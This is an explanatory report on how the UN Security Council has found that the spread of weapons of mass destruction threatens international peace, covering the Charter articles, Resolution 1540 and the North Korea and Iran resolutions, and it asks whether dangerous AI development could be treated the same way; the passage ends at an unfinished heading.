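# Security Council findings that weapons programs threaten international peace, and whether dangerous AI development could be treated the same way

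## Threats to the peace and armed attacks in the UN Charter

The United Nations Security Council is a body of fifteen states with the main responsibility for international peace. It has found more than once that the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons threatens that peace, and in response it has ordered governments to control exports, freeze assets and halt trade. The Council did not call a weapons program an armed attack in any of those decisions. Dangerous AI development here means training or running AI systems that could cause mass harm across borders, through misuse or loss of human control. Whether the Council could also treat it as a threat to the peace depends first on the Charter, the 1945 treaty that founded the United Nations and gave the Council its powers.

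Under the UN Charter, a "threat to the peace" allows the Security Council to order sanctions or force, while an "armed attack" allows a state to fight back without first getting permission. In a hypothetical case, state A enriches uranium in a hidden plant, and its neighbor, state B, finds out. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and a bomb needs a much higher share than power station fuel does. State A has not built a bomb or threatened anyone.

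### The ban on force and the right of self-defense

Article 2(4) requires every member to refrain from "the threat or use of force" against another state's territory or independence, or in any other way that goes against the UN's purposes. If B bombs A's hidden plant, it has used force on A's territory and needs an exception to this rule. Lawyers accept two, authorization by the Council and self-defense. Some governments have claimed others, such as rescuing a population from its own rulers, but those remain in dispute. A has probably not broken Article 2(4), because running centrifuges is not a use of force, and a secret program is hard to describe as a threat to use force.

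Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers enforcement, ends with Article 51, on self-defense. Under this article a state keeps its "inherent" right to defend itself, alone or with allies, "if an armed attack occurs" against a UN member. The state must immediately report its actions to the Security Council, and the right lasts only until the Council has taken the measures necessary to maintain the peace. Customary international law also requires the force to be necessary and proportionate.

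The UN Charter does not define an armed attack, so judges have had to work out part of the meaning. In *Case Concerning the Military and Paramilitary Activities in and Against Nicaragua* (1986), the International Court of Justice, the UN's court, ruled on American support for the contras, rebels who were fighting the Nicaraguan government. The United States had largely financed, trained and armed one of the contra forces, and people in its pay had laid mines in or near Nicaraguan ports. It claimed to be acting in collective self-defense, chiefly on behalf of El Salvador. The court rejected that justification by twelve votes to three. It distinguished the gravest uses of force, which amount to armed attacks, from lesser ones, which do not. A state subjected to unlawful force therefore does not always have a right of self-defense.

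A later case comes closer to B's position. In 1998 Uganda sent troops deep into eastern Congo and claimed self-defense, citing raids by a rebel group, the Allied Democratic Forces. The International Court of Justice rejected that claim, according to its *Summary of the Judgment of 19 December 2005* (2005). Uganda had justified the operation as securing its "legitimate security interests", and the judges found that the aims its high command had written down did not fit self-defense. Uganda had not reported to the Council or claimed that Congo's own army had attacked it, and there was no satisfactory proof that the Congolese government was involved in the rebels' raids. The Court found that Uganda had gravely violated Article 2(4).

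Neither judgment concerned a weapons program, so both apply to the uranium case only by analogy. Still, B could plead little besides "security interests", because none of A's soldiers have crossed the border.

Lawyers have long disagreed about whether B must wait until it is attacked. Some read "occurs" literally and say it must, while many others would let B strike first if an attack is about to begin. Neither reading would allow B to bomb the hidden plant, because A has no bomb to launch and may never decide to build one. An air raid today would be covered only by a much broader right to prevent a danger that might arise years from now, and that claim has found little support among governments.

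### What the Council can do, article by article

B, like any member, can also bring the situation to the Council's attention under Article 35, and the Council may investigate it under Article 34. Both articles are in Chapter VI, on the peaceful settlement of disputes, under which the Council mostly makes recommendations. To impose sanctions or authorize force, the Council has to act under Chapter VII, starting with Article 39.

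Under Article 39, the Council determines whether there exists "any threat to the peace, breach of the peace, or act of aggression", then makes recommendations or decides on measures. The UN's guide to Council practice, *Actions with Respect to Threats to the Peace, Breaches of the Peace*, states that the Council cannot adopt enforcement measures without this determination. A breach of the peace or an act of aggression implies that hostilities, or something close to them, have begun. A threat to the peace comes earlier and is the lowest of the three situations. Article 1 lists the "prevention and removal of threats to the peace" first among the organization's tasks, which implies that the Council should act early.

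The founders defined none of the three terms. Al-Jbori (2026) argues in *Is there a credibility gap at the heart of the UN Charter?* that they had in mind the classic case of one state attacking another, but left the words open so that the Council could respond to unforeseen crises. Al-Jbori's examples of the Council using that flexibility include its findings on apartheid in South Africa, the wars in the former Yugoslavia, the atrocities in Rwanda and the collapse of order in Haiti. The Council has also identified threats that are not tied to particular countries. The United Nations guide places the proliferation of weapons of mass destruction in a separate class of "potential or generic threats", alongside terrorism and the illicit traffic in small arms.

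So the Council may act on A's plant before a bomb exists. It could cite the secrecy, the level of enrichment, or the likelihood that B will start its own program in response, and the Charter does not require it to prove what A intends. The extent of this discretion is disputed, though even de la Serna Galván, who wants the Council to keep to the Charter's purposes and the ordinary rules of treaty interpretation, finds no explicit limit in the text.

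Article 2(7) bars the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state," but it makes an exception for enforcement measures under Chapter VII. Once the Council has made its determination and imposed such measures, A cannot successfully object that what it does in its own laboratories is its own business.

Under **Article 40**, the Council may call on the parties to take provisional steps to keep the situation from getting worse before it recommends or decides on further measures. In past conflicts these steps have typically been ceasefires, troop withdrawals and access for relief supplies. For A, the equivalent would be stopping its centrifuges during inspections. Such steps do not prejudice anyone's legal claims, so A could comply without conceding wrongdoing. If A refuses, the Council must "duly take account" of the refusal.

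Article 41 covers measures short of armed force. It says these "may include" interrupting trade, transport and communications and breaking off diplomatic relations, and the Council has not treated the list as closed. It has used the article to impose trade and arms embargoes, travel bans and financial restrictions, and also to create the criminal tribunals for Yugoslavia and Rwanda and a fund to compensate victims of Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. It could forbid all states to sell centrifuge parts to State A, or require them to freeze the bank accounts of the engineers who run the plant.

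**Article 42** lets the Council turn to force if it considers that the measures in Article 41 "would be inadequate or have proved to be inadequate". The Council therefore need not try sanctions before deciding that they will fail. The founders expected member states to place troops at the Council's disposal through special agreements under Article 43, but no state ever concluded one. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst (2004), in *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, call those provisions a dead letter and say that the Council instead authorizes member states to use force with their own armies. They add that the Council rarely specifies which article it is acting under. A resolution that invokes Chapter VII may therefore contain only sanctions, so a government that wants to bomb A's plant has to find an authorization to use force in the text, beyond the reference to Chapter VII.

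### Why the decisions bind

States must obey the Council because they agreed in advance, in Article 25, to "accept and carry out the decisions of the Security Council". In its *Advisory Opinion of 21 June 1971* (1971), on South Africa's refusal to leave Namibia after the UN had ended its mandate there, the International Court of Justice found no support in the Charter for the argument that Article 25 covers only enforcement measures under Chapter VII. It noted that the drafters had placed Article 25 among the Council's general functions and powers, directly after Article 24, and that the article would be superfluous if it concerned enforcement alone, because Articles 48 and 49 already make enforcement decisions binding. The Court held that a decision binds every member, including states that voted against it and states with no seat on the Council.

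Not every line of a resolution is a decision, however. The International Court of Justice has said that whether a provision is binding depends on the terms of the text, the discussions that led to it, the Charter provisions that the Council invoked, and the surrounding circumstances. The verb alone does not settle the question, since the Court held that a paragraph opening with "Calls upon", which sounds like a request, was binding on members.

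Under Article 103, a member's obligations under the Charter prevail over its obligations under any other international agreement when the two conflict. Suppose a third state, C, has promised in a treaty to deliver equipment for A's nuclear industry, and the Council then imposes an embargo. C must stop the deliveries, and A cannot use the treaty to insist on them. If C loses money by obeying, Article 50 lets it consult the Council about its losses but gives it no right to compensation. Article 25 is enough to hold A itself to an order to stop, even if A has a treaty right to peaceful nuclear technology, because A can leave that right unused without breaking a promise to anyone.

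### How the Council votes

Each of the Security Council's fifteen members has one vote under Article 27. Procedural decisions need nine votes in favor and cannot be vetoed. All other decisions, including a determination under Article 39, need nine votes in favor "including the concurring votes of the permanent members" (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States).

Taken literally, the Charter's phrase "the concurring votes of the permanent members" would require all five to vote yes. South Africa made this argument in the Namibia proceedings, because two permanent members had abstained on the resolution requesting the International Court of Justice's opinion. The judges replied that the Council's members had consistently accepted that a voluntary abstention does not prevent a resolution from being adopted. A permanent member has to vote against a resolution to block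 it.

A resolution against A passes if three permanent and six elected members vote for it, China and Russia abstain, and the other four elected members vote against it. It fails if fourteen members vote for it and one permanent member votes against it. Even without a veto, it fails if only eight members vote for it.

A party to a dispute must abstain from Security Council votes under Chapter VI and on certain regional settlements, but it need not abstain under Chapter VII. A permanent member can therefore veto a finding that its own conduct threatens the peace.

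### The two triggers compared

| | Threat to the peace (Article 39) | Armed attack (Article 51) |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Council, with nine votes and no veto | The attacked state at first; the Council or a court may later disagree |
| How near the danger must be | No attack need be close; the Council has acted on potential threats | An attack has begun or, on a wider reading, is about to begin |
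| Whether wrongdoing is needed | No | Yes: grave and unlawful force, which the defender must be able to trace to the state it strikes |
| What response is allowed | Recommendations, provisional measures, sanctions, or force if the Council authorizes it | Necessary and proportionate force by the victim and its allies, until the Council has taken the necessary measures |
| A's secret enrichment | Qualifies, if the Council so determines | Does not qualify |

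The least obvious of these differences is that the Council can find a threat to the peace even when no state has broken the law. A state without nuclear weapons that has joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons has promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, so a hidden plant would normally put it in breach. But a few states never joined. If A is one of them, it may have broken no rule of international law by enriching uranium, but the Council could still determine that the plant threatens the peace and order A to close it. That order would create a legal duty for A under Article 25. If A then ignored the order, it would be breaking the law, but its defiance would be no more an armed attack than the enrichment was, so B would gain no right to bomb the plant unless the Council authorized force.

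If A is itself a permanent member, it can veto a determination under Article 39, however alarming the plant. Its veto could not take away B's right to defend itself once A had launched its missiles.

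## Resolution 1540 and the general finding that proliferation threatens the peace

State A's hidden plant would be a danger in one country. The Council has also found, more broadly, that the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, known as proliferation, threatens international peace wherever it happens. Proliferation includes spread to private groups as well as governments, and it covers the means to make or deliver the weapons as well as the weapons themselves. The Council first took this position in 1992 and attached binding duties to it in 2004, in Resolution 1540.

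### From a statement in 1992 to a resolution in 1998

On 31 January 1992, a few weeks after the Soviet Union broke up, the Council held a meeting of heads of state and government. Its president issued a statement (S/23500) on behalf of all fifteen members, declaring that the proliferation of weapons of mass destruction is a threat to international peace and security. The members also underlined the need for all states "to prevent proliferation in all its aspects", a phrase the Council later copied into Resolution 1540. The Council adopts presidential statements by consensus, without a vote, and this one imposed no obligations.

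In May 1998 India and then Pakistan tested nuclear weapons. Neither had joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, so the tests did not violate it. The Council responded on 6 June with Resolution 1172, which condemned the tests and again described the spread of all weapons of mass destruction as a threat to the peace. The Council did not act under Chapter VII or impose sanctions, and both countries kept their weapons.

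These declarations rest on the idea that the more states have such weapons, the more likely someone is to use them, as Ahlström explains in *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540*. Ahlström also points to the long debate between the political scientists Scott Sagan and Kenneth Waltz, in which Waltz disputed this idea and argued that a slow spread of nuclear weapons could make states more cautious. The Council has never had to rebut Waltz, because Article 39 does not require it to give reasons for its findings.

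### What prompted Resolution 1540

Until 2001, diplomats working on proliferation worried mainly about governments. The Aum Shinrikyo sect had attacked Tokyo with nerve agent in 1995, but according to Ahlström it took the attacks of 11 September 2001 to put private groups on the international agenda. Al-Qaeda's interest in these weapons added to the alarm, and the press reported that Osama bin Laden had called acquiring them a "religious duty".

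The existing treaties suited this danger poorly because governments had written them to restrain one another. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 does require its members to pass criminal laws that bind private individuals, and the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention of 1972 imposes a looser version of this duty. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has no equivalent. Amending any of them would have taken years of negotiation, and talks on a separate treaty against nuclear terrorism had already stalled in the General Assembly. Some supplier countries also coordinated their export rules in informal groups, which could change their guidelines quickly but had few members.

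In 2003, investigators exposed a private network led by the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan. One of its shipments, of centrifuge parts made in Malaysia, was bound for Libya aboard a German-owned ship, the BBC China. Khan confessed on television in February 2004. Before the network was exposed, governments had thought of private groups mostly as buyers of weapons technology, but Khan's network was selling it to states.

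The United States had already responded with the Proliferation Security Initiative, which President George W. Bush announced in May 2003. Its members agreed to search ships and aircraft for weapons cargo. But membership was voluntary and by invitation only, as the Stimson Center's *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540* recounts, and the initiative was not based on any legal instrument. Britain had meanwhile suggested to its European partners that the Council set up a counter-proliferation committee. At the General Assembly that autumn, Britain complained that the Council had not addressed proliferation for ten years, a claim that overlooked Resolution 1172.

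Bush asked the Council, in a speech to the General Assembly on 23 September 2003, for a resolution calling on all UN members to make proliferation a crime, enact strict export controls and secure sensitive materials on their own territory. The final text included all three.

### How the permanent members negotiated it

Datan (2005), in *Security Council Resolution 1540*, traces the talks draft by draft. The first text circulated among the five permanent members in October 2003, and only they formally took part until March 2004. At times a new draft appeared every three or four days. Ahlström reports that the small number of participants caused consternation among other governments. Datan is less critical, noting that the drafts also reached other states, journalists and campaign groups, who sent back comments. Datan believes the negotiators allowed this deliberately.

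Some of the most important changes came between 16 and 19 December 2003. The drafters added the words "Acting under Chapter VII" to the two paragraphs on national laws and domestic controls, and inserted "and enforce" into the duty to set up controls. By January the reference to Chapter VII covered all the operative paragraphs, the numbered ones in which the Council decides, requests or recommends something.

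"Interdict" was the hardest word to agree on. The December drafts called on states "to cooperate to prevent, and if necessary interdict," shipments that would contribute to proliferation, which would have given the Council's support to the American-led searches at sea. By 24 March 2004 the drafters had replaced this with "cooperative action to prevent illicit trafficking". China was the last permanent member to agree to the text, and did so only after "interdict" was removed.

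States without nuclear weapons also changed the text once they could formally see it. The early drafts did not mention disarmament. The drafters added one reference after the draft left the permanent members' circle in March and another after an open Council meeting on 22 April. They also deleted the phrase "illicit acquisition", because it implied that some acquisition of these weapons might be lawful. At the April meeting, most of the governments that spoke supported the resolution's aims, but most also had reservations about the Council imposing general duties on every state. Lawyers have pursued that objection ever since. The Council adopted the resolution unanimously on 28 April 2004.

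### The opening finding

The UN Security Council opens *Resolution 1540 (2004)* by affirming that proliferation of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and of their means of delivery, "constitutes a threat to international peace and security". This sentence is in the preamble, which gives the Council's reasons and creates no duties. The Council wrote "affirming" rather than "determining", the term based on Article 39, and did not mention that article. Ahlström nevertheless considers the explicit wording significant because it opens the way to measures under Chapter VII.

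Ahlström also notes that this finding was new because it was abstract and tied to no particular crisis, whereas the Council had previously used Chapter VII against more or less specific threats. The 1992 statement had been just as abstract, but it was not binding, and Resolution 1172 concerned the conduct of two countries. In 2004 the Council for the first time combined a general finding about proliferation with Chapter VII and orders to every state.

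The finding is also broader than most of the duties that follow it. It covers both a government building its first nuclear bomb and a sect making nerve agent, but the first two duties concern only non-state actors, such as the sect.

### The three duties

In paragraph 1 of Resolution 1540, the Council decided that all states must refrain from "any form of support" to non-state actors that attempt to develop, acquire, make, possess, transport, transfer or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A government can comply with this requirement without passing a law.

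Paragraph 2 demands more. Every state must adopt and enforce "appropriate effective laws" that prohibit any non-state actor from doing these things, and the laws must also cover attempts, accomplices and financiers. The phrase "in particular for terrorist purposes" makes terrorism the main concern but not a condition, so the laws must apply even to a smuggler who only wants money. This wording also spared the Council from having to define "terrorist", a term whose meaning governments have never agreed on.

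Paragraph 3 requires four kinds of domestic controls. States must account for sensitive items and secure them during production, use, storage and transport, protect them physically, and police their borders against trafficking and brokering. They must also control exports, including goods that only pass through their ports, along with the financing and transport of such trade, and punish violations. The wording is not limited to non-state actors, so states must also control sales to foreign governments.

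Datan treats these three paragraphs as legally binding and the rest as political commitments. This division is slightly too simple, since paragraphs 4 and 5 also begin with "Decides". From paragraph 6 on, the Council mostly "calls upon" states to take steps such as drawing up lists of controlled goods, joining the relevant treaties and informing industry. In paragraph 7, it invites richer states to help those that lack the laws, experience or money to comply.

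The words "appropriate" and "effective" leave much to each government's judgment. The Stimson Center notes that countries differ over what counts as appropriate, although model laws and shared examples have since narrowed the differences. A port state with heavy container traffic and a landlocked state with no chemical industry could pass very different laws and both claim to comply.

### The committee, the treaties and the definitions

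In paragraph 4, the Council set up a committee of all its members for up to two years to report on implementation, and called on states to submit a first report within six months. The committee, known as the 1540 Committee, still exists.

Paragraph 5 bars any interpretation of the resolution that would "conflict with or alter the rights and obligations" of parties to the nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties, or alter the responsibilities of the agencies that inspect nuclear and chemical sites. Without this clause, a government could have argued that the Council had used Article 103 to override a treaty right, such as the right to peaceful nuclear technology. The clause also leaves unchanged the status of the five states that the nuclear treaty recognizes as nuclear powers, which are the Council's five permanent members.

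The resolution's definitions appear in a footnote and apply "for the purpose of this resolution only". A **non-state actor** is an individual or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of ..." in the activity concerned. As Ahlström points out, motive is irrelevant, so the definition covers both a terrorist cell and a commercial network like Khan's. An engineer who runs centrifuges for her government is not a non-state actor, but she becomes one if she sells the designs without authorization. A company that works with its government's permission also falls outside the definition, which would be awkward for any AI version of 1540. Datan observes that the definition let the Council avoid addressing a state's own responsibility for proliferation.

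**Means of delivery** are missiles, rockets and other unmanned systems "specially designed" to carry these weapons. This excludes crewed aircraft, and Ahlström concludes that the definition covers few existing systems other than nuclear missiles.

**Related materials** is a much broader category. It covers materials, equipment and technology that could be used for the weapons and that appear in "relevant multilateral treaties and arrangements" or on national control lists. The Council did not specify which treaties, arrangements or national lists it meant, and many of the goods have ordinary civilian uses.

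### What the Council left out

Resolution 1540 named no state, imposed no sanctions and authorized no force. It cited Chapter VII as a whole and no single article. If a government ignores its duties, the only consequence in the text is the Council's stated intention, in paragraph 11, to monitor implementation and "take further decisions which may be required". Datan still thought there were rational grounds to worry that a government might one day claim that such a text gave it a right to use force. The United States and the United Kingdom had recently claimed that Resolution 1441 of 2002 was a sufficient basis for their war in Iraq, although other Council members disagreed.

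Resolution 1540 would require state C, where a firm wants to sell A centrifuge parts, to have export controls and to punish the firm if it evades them. It would not close A's plant, because A's engineers work with their government's authority. State B could quote the resolution's opening finding when it asks the Council to act, but the Council would still have to decide whether A's program itself threatens the peace.

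The Council confirmed that last step in Resolution 1887 of 2009, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). The preamble repeats that proliferation is a threat to international peace and security, but paragraph 1 refers any situation of non-compliance with non-proliferation obligations to the Council, "which will determine if that situation constitutes a threat". This determination would be unnecessary if the general finding had already settled every case. The Council can draw on the finding as a standing statement of concern, but it still has to make a political decision about whether a given country's conduct is a threat.

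### What the resolution has achieved

In the 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council* (2025), its chair said that 185 of the 193 UN members had reported on the measures they had taken or planned. Governments write these reports themselves, though, and a state needs to have submitted only one to be counted. Only 39 states had submitted the voluntary action plans that the committee encourages, 48 plans in all. By March 2026, 157 states had named an official as a point of contact, according to *Non-Proliferation* (2026), a briefing by Security Council Report, an independent organization in New York that follows the Council's work. The appointment may mean little in practice. A survey cited by the Stimson Center reached 105 of these officials, and many of the 34 who replied had trouble with reporting or were unsure of their role.

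The evidence on laws is less precise. In December 2016 the Council endorsed a review of implementation that, according to the United Nations (2016), found that states had adopted more legally binding measures against proliferation. A preliminary United Nations briefing on the same review had called the increase since 2010 "steady – albeit slow". Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation (1540 Committee)* (2016) describes significant differences in implementation between regions, between the three types of weapon, and between export controls and laws banning private activity. It is hard to say how many of the new laws exist because of Resolution 1540, since members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had to pass some of them anyway.

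Help for poorer states has been the weakest part. The committee received 14 requests for assistance and 45 offers between its previous full review and the one that ended in 2016, but very few of the offers answered a request and led to help. The committee updated its system for matching requests with offers in November 2024, and in 2025 it received five new requests. By then, 46 states and 20 organizations were potential donors.

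The committee can do little more than encourage states. The Council organized the committee's experts into a formal group in 2011, but according to the Stimson Center, they have no mandate to approach a government uninvited and may not tell a state directly how best to carry out the resolution. The committee is slow even to give advice. In 2011 the Council asked it to consider preparing a voluntary technical guide for states, and it approved one, on export controls, in September 2025.

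The Security Council first gave the 1540 Committee a two-year mandate, then renewed it several times, once for ten years until April 2021, according to a United Nations background paper. Resolution 2663 of November 2022 extended the mandate of the committee and its experts until 30 November 2032, according to Security Council Report.

### The deadlock over experts and the work program

In August 2025, the committee still had not adopted the program of work it is supposed to adopt each year, and posts in its expert group were vacant. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Reaffirms Importance of 1540 Committee*, the American delegate told the Council that Russia was keeping the experts away from conferences and training courses, especially those sponsored by Western countries or covering sensitive subjects such as synthetic pathogens. He also accused China of blocking the work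 program by spreading false claims about how export controls affect trade, and China's delegate rejected the accusation.

Behind the accusations, states disagree on substance. Russia regards the committee as a body that helps states on request, and it called any control or oversight function unacceptable. It also objected to bringing in other topics, including digital development and information security. That objection would probably make it harder to extend the committee's work to AI, which Algeria's delegate said at the same meeting had intensified the danger. China wants restrictions on peaceful technology for developing countries lifted. Pakistan warned that the supplier groups behind export controls must not become cartels.

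These disagreements matter a great deal because the committee approves its experts' proposals only if no member objects. Any of the fifteen members, permanent or elected, can therefore stop an expert from attending a workshop.

By March 2026 the committee's position had partly improved. It had adopted a program for 1 February 2026 to 31 January 2027 and had a new coordinator for its experts, Luiz Carlos de Faria of Brazil. In the UK government's *Resolution 1540 remains as important to international security today*, the British delegate welcomed the agreement but warned that such consensus "cannot be taken for granted". The expert group still had only six of its nine members. The United States wanted the committee to supervise the experts less, while Russia insisted on strict direction.

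The committee also had no chair, because Council members fill the chairs of all their committees as a package and in 2026 could not agree whether to include the committee on Iran sanctions. China and Russia deny that the Iran committee exists, because they do not accept that UN sanctions on Iran came back into force in 2025. According to Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), each month's Council president stands in for the missing chairs but handles only urgent business, partly because of the workload and partly because some members fear that normal service would remove the pressure to settle. A similar delay in 2025 lasted until 29 May. The 2026 delay had not ended by 19 August 2026, when The National's *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (2026) reported that it was the longest in the Council's history. By December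 2027, the 1540 Committee must complete its next full review of how states have carried out the resolution.

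## The wording of the North Korea and Iran resolutions

Since 2006 the Council has considered whether one country's program threatens the peace mainly in two cases, North Korea and Iran. It expressly found that North Korea's conduct was a threat to the peace. It imposed binding sanctions on Iran for years without ever stating that Iran's program was such a threat, and lawyers still disagree about whether that omission matters.

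### Two resolutions in July 2006

North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and later claimed to have built nuclear weapons. On 5 July 2006 it test-fired a series of ballistic missiles. Japan proposed a resolution under Chapter VII, but China said it would veto one, as the legal news service JURIST reported in *UN Security Council adopts compromise resolution putting sanctions on North Korea* (2006). Ten days after the launches, the Council unanimously adopted a compromise.

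In *Resolution 1695 (2006)*, the UN Security Council affirmed that North Korea's missile launches "jeopardize peace, stability and security in the region and beyond" and repeated the general finding from Resolution 1540 that proliferation threatens the peace. But it said it was acting under its "special responsibility" for peace, a paraphrase of Article 24, and did not mention Chapter VII. It demanded that North Korea suspend its ballistic missile activity and required other states to keep missile goods from reaching the country.

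According to the Namibia opinion, the Council can bind members under Article 25 without mentioning Chapter VII, so JURIST was too quick to conclude from the omission of Chapter VII that the resolution was not binding. But the omission did leave North Korea and its suppliers room to argue about whether the resolution was binding.

Iran's case was closer to that of state A and its hidden plant. Iran was a party to the treaty and said that all its nuclear work was peaceful, but it had kept an enrichment plant at Natanz secret until an exile group exposed it in 2002. By the spring of 2006, after more than three years of inquiries, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) still could not give assurances that Iran had no undeclared nuclear material. The agency's Board of Governors had asked Iran to suspend enrichment and reprocessing, the extraction of plutonium from used reactor fuel, but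 could not compel it to do either.

On 31 July 2006, the UN Security Council adopted *Resolution 1696 (2006)* by fourteen votes to one, with Qatar against. The Council was "concerned by the proliferation risks presented by the Iranian nuclear programme" and acted under Article 40, which covers provisional measures, "in order to make mandatory the suspension required by the IAEA". It gave Iran until 31 August to comply and announced that it would otherwise adopt measures under Article 41.

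The Council adopted the two resolutions within sixteen days. The first referred to a threat to the peace but did not cite Chapter VII, and the second cited Chapter VII without mentioning such a threat.

### The express finding on North Korea

North Korea announced its first nuclear test on 9 October 2006, and the Council adopted Resolution 1718 five days later. It expressed concern that the claimed test and the earlier missile launches had increased tension "in the region and beyond", and determined "therefore that there is a clear threat to international peace and security". *Security Council Resolution 1718 on North Korea's Nuclear Test*, published by the American Society of International Law, confirms that this was the Article 39 finding and that the two earlier resolutions on the country, from 1993 and July 2006, did not explicitly refer to Chapter VII.

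The Council based its finding on North Korea's claim to have carried out a nuclear test. American intelligence officials did not publicly confirm a nuclear explosion until 16 October, two days after the vote. The Council also gave a modest reason for its finding, which was that North Korea's neighbors had become more alarmed. According to the United Nations, the American ambassador, John Bolton, went much further in the chamber and called the announced test the gravest threat to peace the Council had ever faced. The preamble does express the Council's "gravest concern" over the claimed test, as the American Society of International Law notes, but the finding itself describes the threat only as "clear".

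After North Korea's second nuclear test, in May 2009, the Council only had to extend its earlier finding. In *Resolution 1874 (2009)*, it determined "that there continues to exist a clear threat to international peace and security". It used the same wording in Resolution 2397 in December 2017, after North Korea had launched an intercontinental-range missile.

None of the Iran resolutions contains a finding that the country's nuclear program threatens international peace. In December 2006, after Iran ignored the August deadline, the UN Security Council repeated its concern about "proliferation risks" in Resolution 1737, cited Iran's failure to comply with the earlier demand, and invoked Article 41. It used the same wording in 2007, 2008 and 2010. Resolution 2231 of 2015, which endorsed the nuclear agreement between Iran and six powers, omits even the phrase about risks.

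| Resolution | Occasion | How the Council described the danger | Legal basis it cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1695 (July 2006) | North Korean missile launches | Launches "jeopardize peace, stability and security" | Its "special responsibility" for peace |
| 1718 (October 2006) | North Korea's claimed nuclear test | "A clear threat to international peace and security" | Chapter VII, with measures under Article 41 |
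| 1874 (June 2009) | Second North Korean test | A clear threat "continues to exist" | Chapter VII, with measures under Article 41 |
| 2397 (December 2017) | North Korean long-range missile | A clear threat continues to exist | Chapter VII, with measures under Article 41 |
| 1696 (July 2006) | Iran's resumed enrichment | "Proliferation risks" | Article 40 |
| 1737 (December 2006) | Iran's refusal to suspend | "Proliferation risks" and continued non-compliance | Article 41 |
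| 1929 (June 2010) | Further enrichment and a second plant, near Qom | "Proliferation risks" and continued non-compliance | Article 41 |
| 2231 (July 2015) | Nuclear agreement with Iran | No finding or statement of risk | Article 41, in individual paragraphs |

### Whether the Council can make the finding by implication

In March 2008, after the third round of sanctions, Iran's foreign minister argued in a letter to the Secretary-General that the Council had never determined the Iranian program to be a threat to the peace and therefore had no power to use Chapter VII against it. The UN's guide to Council practice also treats the determination as a precondition for enforcement measures, and the fifteen governments that adopted Resolution 1737 on Iran had expressly made one about North Korea ten weeks earlier.

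The Iran resolutions contain no language from Article 39, and it is hard to believe that the drafters simply forgot it, because they evidently consulted the rest of Chapter VII. In Resolution 1696 the Council was "determined to prevent an aggravation of the situation", which borrows from the opening of Article 40. In Resolution 1737 it was "determined to give effect to its decisions", which borrows from Article 41. In the next sanctions resolution, 1747 of March 2007, it recalled the duty of states to "join in affording mutual assistance", a phrase from Article 49.

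Lawyers who defend the resolutions answer that the Charter requires the Council to "determine" that a threat exists but does not prescribe any wording for doing so. Since the Council can use Articles 40 and 41 only where there is a threat, invoking them means it must have concluded that there is one. Iran can reply that this makes Article 39 worthless, because every use of the power would then prove that the condition for using it had been met. That reply is logically strong, but it is weaker as an account of what Article 39 protects. A target state's main safeguard is the vote, and the same vote that adopts the sanctions would have adopted an explicit finding of a threat.

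Resolution 1696 has a narrower defense. Provisional measures under Article 40 come before any recommendations or sanctions, so some lawyers conclude that the Council can also order them before it determines that there is a threat to the peace. If they are right, the first demand that Iran stop enriching was valid. This argument does not cover Resolution 1737, which imposed sanctions under Article 41.

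The Iran resolutions of 2006 and 2007 neither repeat the Council's general finding of 2004 nor mention Resolution 1540, which makes it harder to argue that the Council was applying that finding to Iran. The Council later reaffirmed both the finding and its Iran resolutions in Resolution 1887 of 2009, as reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, but that resolution also leaves each case to a separate determination.

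The Council came closest to an express finding about Iran's program in June 2011, when it adopted Resolution 1984. The full text, printed in the United Nations' *Security Council Authorizes Expert Panel Helping to Monitor Sanctions on Iran* (2011), includes a paragraph "determining that proliferation of weapons of mass destruction" continues to threaten the peace. This is an express determination, but it refers to proliferation everywhere. It also came four and a half years after the first sanctions, in a resolution that did little more than extend the mandate of the panel monitoring them for another year.

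The wording was also borrowed. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1928 (2010)*, which renewed the equivalent panel for North Korea, makes the same general finding and cites only Article 41. The Council adopted that text on 7 June 2010. Two days later it adopted Resolution 1929, which imposed its heaviest sanctions ever on Iran, and returned to the phrase "proliferation risks".

Even if the general finding that proliferation threatens the peace carries over, Iran's program presented a *risk* of proliferation, which is strictly a risk of a threat. A defender can say that a threat is already a risk, of war or something like it, and that one more degree of uncertainty makes no difference in kind. This is a fair answer, given how freely the Council has used the term "threat", but it means accepting that the Council may act when any harm is still two steps away.

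Two opinions of the International Court of Justice give the defenders some support. In its 1962 opinion on the expenses of UN peacekeeping, the court held that when the UN takes action appropriate to one of its stated purposes, the presumption is that it has acted within its powers. In the Namibia opinion, the court presumed that properly passed resolutions were validly adopted. A state could in principle overturn either presumption, but Iran would have the burden of doing so, and no international court has ruled on its argument.

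On the reasoning of the Namibia opinion, Article 25 could make the order to stop enriching, and perhaps the trade restrictions too, binding on members even if Chapter VII were unavailable. But the order would then fall outside the exception in Article 2(7) for Chapter VII enforcement measures, so a state could object that the matter was within its domestic jurisdiction. This would probably not have mattered for Iran, because a state that has accepted international inspections by treaty can hardly call its compliance with them a purely domestic affair. It might matter a great deal for a state that had signed no such treaty.

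Governments had noticed such a gap before. In July 2002 the Council, acting under Chapter VII, asked the International Criminal Court not to investigate or prosecute certain peacekeepers for a year, without naming a threat to the peace. Canada and other states objected openly, but the resolution stood, as the Iran sanctions did.

Iran's objection therefore identifies a real defect in the drafting, but it is a poor reason for ignoring the sanctions. The softer wording made it politically possible for Russia and China to vote to restrain a program whose military purpose remained unproven, and all the early texts recalled the right of treaty members to peaceful nuclear energy. Governments faced with another technology that has mostly civilian uses would find the Iran wording easier to agree on than the North Korean wording, though they would face the same legal objection.

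### Why the Council cited Article 41

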